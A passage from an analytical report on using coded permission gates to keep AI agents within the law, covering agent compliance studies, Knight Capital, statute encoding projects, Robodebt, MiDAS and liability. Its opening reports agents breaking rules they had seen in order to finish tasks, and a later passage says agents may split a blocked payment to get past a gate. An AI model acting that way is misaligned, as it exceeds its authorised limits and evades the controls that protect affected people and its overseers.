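An agent may also know a rule and still break it while trying to finish a job. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run. When the agents were told to keep going until the task was complete, they broke a rule in 8.5% of runs if the user had stated it, and in 43.6% if it was in an internal document. In 98.3% of the document cases, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Violation rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%. This matters for law because an agent would normally find it in a document.

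Other tests point the same way:

- Okamoto and colleagues told 12 purchasing agents that state regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across the variations they tried, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% by model. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, as if the fine were a price.
- Panavas and colleagues gave agents company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs.
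- *ScrapeBench* (2026) found that agents with access to a website's legal terms did not necessarily comply with them more often.
- In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), agents and people broke copyright at similar rates under neutral instructions, but agents did so substantially more often when both had been told to respect it.

These results come from agents that had a task to complete. A separate model that only judges requests has no such task, and in the hospital trials by Lee, Banerjee and Lee, Claude Opus 4.8 in that role approved none of the unnecessary requests for identifiers. The evidence is therefore stronger against letting an agent check its own compliance than against using model judges in general.

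The harder objection is that testing can't guarantee a model's accuracy. Even 200 correct answers out of 200 are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean 150 mistakes a day in a hospital whose agents make 10,000 calls a day. A fixed rule with an encoding error may make more mistakes than that, but a reviewer can find the faulty line, correct it once, and prove what the new version allows. A reviewer can't trace a model's mistake to a faulty line, and replacing the model may change answers that were right before.

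Many of the failures in Panavas and colleagues' tests involved rules that need no judgment. In an HR task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 searched for their authorisation, found none, and processed the dismissal anyway on a vice president's order. In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request to an insurer with a laboratory result that was one day too old. A gate that compared names or dates could have stopped both, and Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing such controls outside the model. A model judge would be more useful for calls that pass those checks but must also meet a standard like "reasonable", and it could send the doubtful ones to a person with its reasons.

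## What has earlier compliance automation shown?

Governments and firms have run legal rules as software for decades, with mixed results. Automatic checks have worked best for rules that can be reduced to numbers and dates. The most expensive failures include one at a broker, where a technician forgot to update a server, and one in Australia, where the government automated an unlawful policy. Few of them came from a logic error in a single condition.

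### A regulation that demands a gate

The closest precedent for a gate on tool calls is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) applies it to firms that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including firms that let customers trade through their connection. These firms must have automatic controls that stop bad orders before they reach the market, whereas a hospital or bank can choose whether to gate its agents' tool calls.

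Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the controls must be "reasonably designed" to:

- reject orders that would push a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- stop any order that does not yet meet the legal requirements for entering it;
- keep people from trading securities that are off limits to them, and keep unapproved accounts off the system.

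The firm must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer, but it remains responsible for the result. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, periodic testing of the controls is the basis for that certificate.

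Much of the rule is easy to encode because the firm sets the numbers. A risk officer has to judge what limit is "appropriate", but once it is set at $50 million, a program only has to compare two figures. Similarly, a hospital decides on a list of roles and record categories, and a program checks requests against it. The SEC can still find later that the firm's limit was unreasonable or that the firm checked it in the wrong place.

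### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones for different exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was adding code to the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

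A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

On 1 August, the eighth server responded to the flag by running Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending small orders long after it had filled each customer's order. Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

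Knight did have controls. The SEC explains why each of them failed to stop the orders:

| Control | What Knight had | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on incoming orders | Several, in the systems that passed orders to the router | The error arose inside the router |
| Price limit | A cap at 9.5% from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, such as these 212 |
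| Position limit | $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Nothing connected the limit to the sending of orders |
| Monitoring | A screen showing positions after each trade | It raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high |
| Warnings | 97 automatic emails before the market opened, naming Power Peg | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

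Knight's compliance department had earlier concluded that the firm met the rule. Its assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule requires a statement that the controls do comply.

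Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for a different reason.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the market access rule. The trading loss was about 38 times as large, so the fine was probably not other brokers' main incentive to improve their checks.

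The most useful lesson for agents is that the last check should come immediately before the action. Software between the gate and the tool can retry a call or split one call into many, as Knight's router did. If the gate sits before that software, it approves one request but does not check the thousand that may follow. The SEC also faults Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison needs no legal analysis and would have exposed the error at once.

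Policy updates carry the same risk as code updates, since a company that runs eight copies of a gate may change a rule on only seven. Each copy should report which version of the rules it has loaded, and the tools should refuse calls from a copy that is out of date. Knight's router kept trading while staff searched for the cause, so someone also needs the authority to disconnect a misbehaving agent before the cause is known.

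### Statutes as programs

Under Rule 15c3-5, firms write their own limits. More ambitious projects encode the statute itself, as researchers have done with HIPAA and GLBA. The classic example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which translated most of a 1981 law that defines who is a British citizen. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. She covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and the full version has about 500 rules.

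The rules are in the form used by Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states conditions and the computer works out what follows from them. Simplified, the Act's first clause becomes:

```
citizen(x) if
    x was born in the UK
    and x was born on or after 1 January 1983
    and, at the birth, a parent of x was
        a British citizen or settled in the UK
```

Vague conditions were manageable because they appear only at the lowest level of the Act. The program can leave them open and give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Garg and colleagues' *reduce* algorithm later did the same with conditions it could not decide from a log.

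Sergot and colleagues' first version recorded only who was whose parent. They then found that, under later sections of the Act, whether someone is a parent depends on the date. Section 50 makes a man the father only of his legitimate children, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. They had to revise every rule that mentioned parents, and they saw no alternative to trial and error when encoding existing legislation. A hospital that encodes its rules one clause at a time should expect to rewrite the rules it encoded first.

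The Act's hardest clause to encode presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog, however, treats anything it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and denies the baby citizenship, the reverse of what the Act requires. Sergot and colleagues avoided this problem by having the program ask its user some of the negative questions.

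A gate that denies by default contains a similar assumption. Denying by default is a sensible way to protect data, but some laws resolve missing facts in a person's favour. An encoder has to write out each of these presumptions, or the gate will refuse the people they protect.

The exercise also exposed a gap in the law. If the parents are later identified and do not qualify, the reason for the baby's citizenship disappears, but the Act does not provide for this.

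Sergot and colleagues never meant the program to become a working system, and they tested it on only a limited number of cases. It influenced research much more than government. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) write in *Catala* that the large organisations that run legal software never widely adopted logic programming, partly because translation is hard and partly because lawyers and programmers work so far apart.

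#### Catala and French family benefits

Catala, the language that Merigoux and colleagues designed, addresses both problems. A Catala file places each passage of the law next to its code, so a programmer and a lawyer can work through the text together, with the programmer writing the code and the lawyer reviewing it. The language also has a built-in structure for a general rule with exceptions, which is how most statutes are written.

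This differs from the usual practice in French administrations, where lawyers write a long specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. In interviews at one administration, Merigoux and colleagues learned that programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the specification meant. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, and budget limits reduced the number and quality of the tests.

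As a trial, Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits. The calculation draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the program has about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. On their test cases, its results matched the government's online simulator. They then read the simulator's source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found an error the tests had missed. The law exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from an income cap, but OpenFisca applied the cap to them. OpenFisca's code now includes the correction.

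Comparing two programs on sample cases finds errors only in the cases someone thinks to try. This error affected a small group in a few places, and finding it took a close reading of the article. Exceptions in HIPAA or Rule 17a-4 can be just as narrow.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can check the code. They showed 18 French law students, none of whom had programmed before, a Catala version of part of an American tax provision. The students had ten minutes to read it and fifteen minutes for questions. The researchers had planted a bug by reversing a comparison from "at most" to "at least". Seven students said afterwards that they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, and two of those seven spotted the bug.

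The other five students were ready to certify a rule that did the opposite of what the law requires. Merigoux and colleagues call the overall result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and for complete beginners it may be. The study is too small and informal to show reliably how often reviewers miss such errors, and the students did not know American tax law. It is still a warning to any company whose only safeguard is a compliance officer who reads the finished Cedar rules. The officer should also see sample requests that the rules allow and refuse, because a reversed comparison is much easier to notice in an example.

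The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers covered about 15% of that tax provision, though it is reputed to be one of the hardest in the American code. Catala has still come closer to practical use than the British program did. Its family-benefits code ran a public web simulator, and the French tax administration has since worked with Catala's developers on rewriting its income-tax calculation.

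#### Rules as code

Several governments have tried writing a coded version of a law while drafting it, an approach called "rules as code". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, cites an influential OECD paper's definition of the approach as drafting legislation, regulation and policy in machine-consumable languages. New Zealand ran an early trial in 2018 with a team of lawyers, policy staff and programmers. In 2020, New South Wales published a coded version of its community gaming rules for a website that tells charities and clubs whether their raffle needs a permit.

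A tool like the raffle checker gives advice, and an official can correct a wrong answer before anyone relies on it for long. A gate has less room for error because its answer takes effect immediately.

Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to draft bills with digital administration in mind, for instance by using simple rules and objective criteria where possible. This removes ambiguity before a programmer sees the text. But an objective criterion can't take account of unusual circumstances, and a legislature may want officials to do so.

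### Do independent coders agree?

Programmers can get very different results even when they automate speed limits, which look like the easiest laws to code. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti reported an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that the programmers worked separately, using the same record of one car's speed on an hour-long commute. Their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

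The main disagreement was over what counts as one offence. Suppose a car records its speed every second and stays above the limit for five minutes. One program might issue a single ticket and another 300. The law didn't settle this because it was written for a police officer who catches a driver once. Programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the limit. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set correctly.

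The range overstates how much programmers disagree about the same instructions, because some had to follow the letter of the law while others worked from a detailed written specification. But anyone who limits an agent to 20 patient records a day also has to decide how to count, since one call that returns 50 records could be one access or 50.

*When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines software used to enforce European rules on how long truck drivers drive and rest. The software checks tachograph records of those times for violations, but the regulation is often unclear, so in practice programmers decide what is legal. The paper argues that a law meant for automatic enforcement should be as precise as a mathematical text, and it also discusses making the program the official law. That would eliminate encoding errors by definition, but people subject to the law would have to read code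 to learn their duties.

Agreement is also low among people with legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The three had worked together on a larger encoding project. In the first week, each spent up to 7.5 hours alone encoding four exceptions to copyright, such as those for research and parody. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

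Witt and colleagues compared the results by matching text, first as submitted and then after removing differences such as tense, capital letters and filler words.

| Average match between two coders | Week 1, no shared terms | Week 2, shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

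The article's introduction presents the rise from 4.27% to 57.64% as a rise in agreement on rules, but the detailed results show that these figures measure agreement on terms. Even with a shared vocabulary and tidied text, fewer than 40% of rules matched.

Some of the mismatches were harmless. For example, one section gives a right over literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule containing "and not a computer program", while another wrote a general rule, an exception, and a line giving the exception priority. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound, but the text comparison counts them as different. Other differences were more substantive. For the research exception, one coder used a single term for "research or study", while another used eight terms, separating teaching from lecturing and study from research.

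The experiment had three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't establish how much the meeting helped. It does suggest that teams encoding a regulation could benefit from agreeing on the predicates before anyone writes a rule, which takes little effort. Teams that use Cedar can then measure agreement better than by matching text. They can have two people encode the same clause separately and use Cedar's analysis tool to look for requests on which the two versions differ, each of which raises a legal question that somebody should answer deliberately.

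Matching rules can still all be wrong, so Witt and colleagues add a separate step in which they check the code against the methods Australian courts use to interpret statutes. They do not claim that their code is legally correct, because only a court can decide that authoritatively.

### One encoding for a whole industry

If every bank interprets the same reporting rule separately, some will get it wrong, and all will pay for the work. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tried to solve this with a shared, executable version of the rule. At a two-week event in November 2017, participants turned a reporting rule into code that could draw the figures from a bank's data. Pilots with large banks followed in 2018 and 2019.

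After the pilots, the two regulators moved the work into a broader programme to improve data collection. The pilots did not lead to executable rules replacing the written ones. The programme began with common data standards and clearer reporting instructions. Starting there makes sense because shared code is of little use while one bank's "mortgage" includes loans that another bank records elsewhere.

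Shared encoding of rules went further in derivatives trading, where firms already had a common data model. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, publishes code for reporting trades to regulators. The first version covered US rules that took effect in December 2022, and later versions cover the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia and Singapore. BNP Paribas was an early user. A firm can use the code to produce its reports or to check reports from its own system.

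The argument that shared code lowers costs comes mainly from ISDA and its partners, who have an interest in wider adoption. Each firm must still translate its own trade records into the common model, and a mistake in that translation produces a wrong report even if the shared code is correct. A misreading of a rule in the shared code would affect every firm that uses it, although many firms would be looking for such errors and one correction would fix the code for all of them. Hospitals could share an encoding of HIPAA's exceptions in the same way, but each would need its own lists of who needs which data, because those depend on how the hospital organises its work.

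In security compliance, NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a standard format for listing security controls and recording how an organisation meets them. It makes documents easier to exchange and compare, but it does not make a control testable. For segregation of duties, for example, an OSCAL file can record the duties a company has chosen to separate, and a program can check that the field isn't empty, but not whether the company chose the right duties.

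FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, began a redesign called 20x in 2025. It replaces much of the written description with security indicators that providers are expected to check automatically where they can. These checks work well for settings like encryption or multi-factor login. A passing result shows that a setting has the required value, which is weaker evidence of security than a fall in incidents.

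### Errors at scale

#### Robodebt

From 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

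Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme counts that A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and she must pay money back unless she can prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

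An average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Witt and colleagues put the resulting class action settlement at more than A$1.8 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was additional compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

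Witt and colleagues describe the legal errors as "inadvertently encoded", which seems too generous. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The programmers appear to have built what the policy called for. Testing the code against the policy would not have caught the legal error, because the policy itself was unlawful.

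#### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015. The system looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, and it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. It then sent the claimant an online questionnaire and could record a finding of fraud if the claimant did not answer within about ten days. Many people never saw the questions because the system posted them to online accounts they no longer used.

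Fraud under Michigan law required intent. Failing to answer a question is very weak evidence of intent, especially when the person may not have received it. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the roughly 22,600 cases in which staff had also played a part. Human involvement was associated with a much lower error rate, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and 44% is still terrible. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

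#### Two different mistakes

MiDAS is a better example of a faulty encoding than Robodebt. The statute required intent, but the software substituted a different condition. A lawyer could have found the substitution in an afternoon by comparing the statute with the program's conditions. Robodebt's software correctly implemented a policy that was itself unlawful, so the remedy was legal advice that officials were willing to follow.

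When a gate makes a wrong decision, a company can tell a coding error from an unlawful policy by comparing the gate's rule with the written policy. If they differ, someone has to correct the rule. If they match, an engineer who quietly changes the code leaves the unlawful policy in place for staff and for every other system that follows it.

Both schemes also put the burden of finding errors on the people they harmed. Many Australians paid debts they did not owe because they lacked the records to dispute them. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often an automatic rule is wrong. A better method is to regularly review a random sample of decisions, including undisputed ones.

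### Where agents differ

A gate for agents is ordinary software, so the lessons from Knight about updates, alerts and shutdown apply without change. The evidence on coder agreement also applies, because the person or model writing the rule must interpret the same ambiguous text.

The agents that call the gate are less predictable than a benefits program, which processes the same form in the same way every year, so its owners can test a new rule on last year's cases. An agent's calls change whenever the company switches models or edits a prompt. A rule that no call has triggered for two years may start to apply a hundred times a day, much as Knight's router ran code that had been idle since 2003. Replaying old logs will not test such a rule, so the team must write cases by hand and rerun them before each model change.

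Agents also react to refusals, for instance by splitting a payment that the gate has blocked. That risk was not measured in any of the earlier cases, so companies that deploy agents should examine the calls that follow a refusal as well as the refusal itself.

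## Who is liable when the encoding is wrong?

When an encoding error lets an agent break the law, the organisation that deployed the gate normally has to answer to the regulator, even if another company wrote the faulty rule. It is less certain whether the people harmed will get compensation, or whether the organisation can recover its losses from the company that wrote the rule. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided a case about a wrongly encoded agent permission. Statutes settle some questions, but others can only be answered by analogy with older cases.

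Suppose a hospital buys a pack of Cedar rules for HIPAA. HIPAA lets therapists use their own psychotherapy notes to treat a patient without the patient's authorization. The vendor misreads this exception as covering anyone who treats the patient, so its rule doesn't check whether the caller wrote the notes. The hospital's agent prepares summaries for doctors before appointments, and in six weeks it makes 1,000 calls that open psychotherapy notes about 400 patients for doctors who did not write them. The gate allows every call, although all of them are unlawful because no patient authorized this use.

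| Claim | Who brings it | Who may have to pay | Main source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | HHS | The hospital, and perhaps the vendor if it handles PHI | HIPAA regulations |
| Compensation | The patients | The hospital, less often the vendor | State law, which varies |
| Recovery of losses | The hospital | The vendor | Their contract |

### The hospital's penalty

Under eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, HHS can penalise a covered entity that has violated the regulations. HHS considers fault only when deciding whether a defence applies and how large the penalty should be. The hospital used the notes without authorization, so it broke the rule no matter who wrote the code.

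The hospital can't blame the AI agent either. HIPAA makes a hospital liable for the acts of its "agents", but there the word means a person or company acting on the hospital's behalf and under its control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so on that view the AI agent's calls are the hospital's own acts.

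The rule about legal agents matters more for the vendor. A vendor that only sells a file of rules never handles PHI, so it is not a business associate and HHS cannot penalise it under HIPAA. A vendor that hosts the gate and receives patient data probably is a business associate. HHS can then penalise both the vendor and the hospital if it finds both responsible. The hospital is also liable for anything the vendor does as its legal agent.

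Under HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (Federal Register, 2013), whether a vendor is a hospital's legal agent depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to give it instructions while the work is under way. If the hospital can only amend the contract or sue, the vendor generally isn't its agent. Calling the vendor an "independent contractor" doesn't change this. HHS says a business associate would probably still be acting as the hospital's agent if it sent an insurer more than the minimum necessary information against the hospital's clear instructions.

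It seems wise for a hospital to keep the power to direct a hosting vendor's work, even though it has an incentive to give that power up because holding it brings liability for more of the vendor's mistakes. The hospital is liable for its own use of the notes in any case, and it needs a quick way to stop the calls.

The size of the penalty depends on fault. The table applies the minimum amounts in HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) to the 400 patients, because HHS expects to count wrongful uses by the number of people affected.

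| Level of fault | How the hospital might reach it | Minimum per violation | Minimum for 400 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and reasonable diligence would not have revealed the violation | Lawyers tested the rule thoroughly, and the error still got through | $145 | $58,000 |
| Reasonable cause | Staff tested the rule but skipped an obvious case | $1,461 | $584,400 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | A manager ignored a therapist's complaint for two weeks, then fixed the rule | $14,602 | $2,190,294 (yearly cap) |
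| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | The manager never acted on the complaint | $73,011 | $2,190,294 (yearly cap) |

A hospital that installed the pack without reviewing it would risk the penalties in the third or fourth row, since willful neglect includes "reckless indifference" to a legal duty. HHS can charge up to $73,011 per violation in the first three rows, so 30 patients would be enough to reach the cap for identical violations in a calendar year. HHS may also penalize inadequate safeguards separately, and it expects to count those violations by the day.

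The actual limits may be much lower. In 2019, HHS announced reduced yearly caps of $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000 for the first three levels, before inflation, according to Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026). The 2026 table still omits these caps. HHS adopted them as a matter of enforcement discretion, so a hospital cannot rely on them as it could on a regulation.

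HHS also may not impose a penalty if the violation did not involve willful neglect and the hospital corrected it within 30 days. An engineer could fix the encoded rule in minutes, but the regulation does not specify what else "corrected" requires once doctors have read the notes. The 30 days run from the date the hospital knew of the violation or, with reasonable diligence, would have known. If the gate's log showed the wrong doctors opening notes in the first week, HHS could argue that the 30 days began then, even if nobody read the log.

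### Banks and their managers

American bank regulators take the same approach to outside suppliers. In 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party risk, under which a bank that hires another company remains responsible for complying with the law. The guidance is not legally binding, but the banks' underlying duties are. The agencies expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing and to monitor it afterwards. A bank reviewing a rule pack would sensibly ask which legal provision each rule implements, who checked it, and how quickly the vendor reports errors.

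The UK goes further by making individuals answerable. Under its Senior Managers regime, financial firms assign responsibility for their main activities to named people. A regulator can sanction a manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove this, so an encoding error does not automatically make anyone personally liable.

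The case of TSB, a British bank, suggests what reasonable steps might involve. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had not made sure that TSB adequately managed the main supplier or got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its rules comply with the law could similarly be at risk. However, the case did not involve AI or encoded law, and the failure was far more visible than a single misread exception would be.

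The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, applies the principle to agents. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm builds or buys the AI system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The FCA also refers to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

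Firms also have to prepare for agents that act for their customers. They should work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and what liabilities they take on by accepting its payments. A bank that encodes these permissions wrongly could therefore face a claim about an agent it does not operate.

Some vendors may need the regulator's permission to operate. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. A company that only writes rules probably does not carry out regulated activities, but one whose agent moves customers' money may well do so.

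These expectations are still general. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits, but that leaves unclear how a firm should prove that a limit matches the law. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that six days before the FCA published its page on agents, a partner at the law firm BCLP complained that the regulator's earlier findings on AI practice did little to clarify what it expects. Managers have good reason to want more detail, because a missing control could end their careers.

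### What the injured can claim

A HIPAA penalty does not automatically compensate the 400 patients, and HIPAA gives them no right to sue. They have to rely on state-law claims such as negligence or breach of confidence. Connecticut's highest court has held that HIPAA can help establish how careful a provider should have been, but other states may differ. Patients also have to show harm that the law recognises, which can be difficult if the only consequence is that another doctor at the same hospital read the notes.

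The hospital probably could not avoid liability by arguing that its software made the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about wrong information, so it is only an analogy for a gate, but a court would probably not treat a faulty permission more leniently.

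European patients would have a clearer claim against the clinic. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for material damage from a breach of the regulation and for non-material damage, which can include distress. They can claim against organisations that decide how to use personal data and those that process it on their behalf. A vendor that only supplied the rules may not fall into either group.

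#### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) may make the vendor liable. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider any failure to do so, which seems to fit a gate well.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm, however, and many encoding errors cause other kinds.

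| What the gate does wrong | Main harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the wrong doctor read therapy notes | Loss of privacy | No, unless it causes medically recognised psychological injury |
| Withholds an allergy record from a doctor | Physical injury | Yes |
| Releases a customer's payment to a fraudster | Lost money | No |
| Lets an agent delete a person's family photos | Destroyed personal data | Yes, if the loss is material and the person cannot restore them for free |
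| Lets an agent delete a sole trader's client files | Destroyed professional data | No |

In healthcare, a false deny is therefore more likely than a false allow to lead to a successful claim. In finance, the directive will rarely help claimants. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), which covers what the directive means for companies that sell agents under their own brand, makes the same distinction between harm to people and lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by their AI agents.

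Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses. An individual has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. It also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was its failure to provide an update that was necessary for safety and within its control. That could matter when the law changes and the vendor leaves the old rule in place.

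It is unclear whether a rule pack counts as a product. The directive excludes information and "the mere source code of software". A Cedar file is text that states legal conditions, like a page from a compliance manual, but it also controls what a machine does. If a company sells a gate with the file built in, the gate is clearly software and the file is probably a component of it. No court can have ruled on this yet, because the directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A hospital that develops a gate for its own use can also count as a manufacturer.

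The new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old one still covers those placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither covers a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. This is the same kind of boundary error as in the AWS example, where a refund of exactly $500 was refused, and national laws or courts will have to correct it.

The EU had also planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over AI when the claim depends on fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

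### What the hospital can recover from the vendor

The contract usually matters most. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the past year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Suppose the hospital pays $60,000 a year for the rule pack and owes HHS a $584,400 penalty. Even if the vendor admits its mistake, this cap would leave the hospital with at least $524,400 of the penalty, plus the cost of lawyers and of notifying patients.

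The standard warranty may not help either, because it typically promises that the software will work as its documentation describes. If the documentation misreads the exception in the same way, the gate has worked as promised. A more useful warranty would state that each rule matches a named legal provision as of a given date, and would require the vendor to notify every customer when it discovers an error. Vendors may refuse to offer this or charge more for it, since their liability would be close to a law firm's liability for advice.

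Without a suitable contract term, the hospital could sue for negligence. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between companies that could have allocated those losses by contract. English courts sometimes allow such claims when one party has taken responsibility for the accuracy of its statements. But in the leading case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the defendant bank won because it had given its credit reference "without responsibility". A vendor whose terms say that the rules are not legal advice would make a similar argument.

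A court might also refuse to let a company pass on a penalty. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition fine from its directors and employees, because the law had imposed liability on the company itself. A hospital that broke the law unknowingly has a better argument than a company that fixed prices, but an indemnity clause still may not cover its fines in every jurisdiction.

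### Can a firm rely on official code?

A firm can use an official encoding of a regulation as evidence that it acted reasonably. But if an encoding differs from the regulation, a court will apply the regulation unless the legislature has given the encoding legal force. The source text may be unofficial too, since the online Code of Federal Regulations, which an encoder would naturally work from, carries a notice that it is "not an official legal edition".

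American courts rarely let people hold the government to a mistaken statement. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the government's local representatives had told Idaho farmers that federal insurance would cover their reseeded wheat. A regulation excluded reseeded wheat, and when the crop failed, the Supreme Court ruled against the farmers. A bank that ran a regulator's faulty code could likewise be held to the regulation as written.

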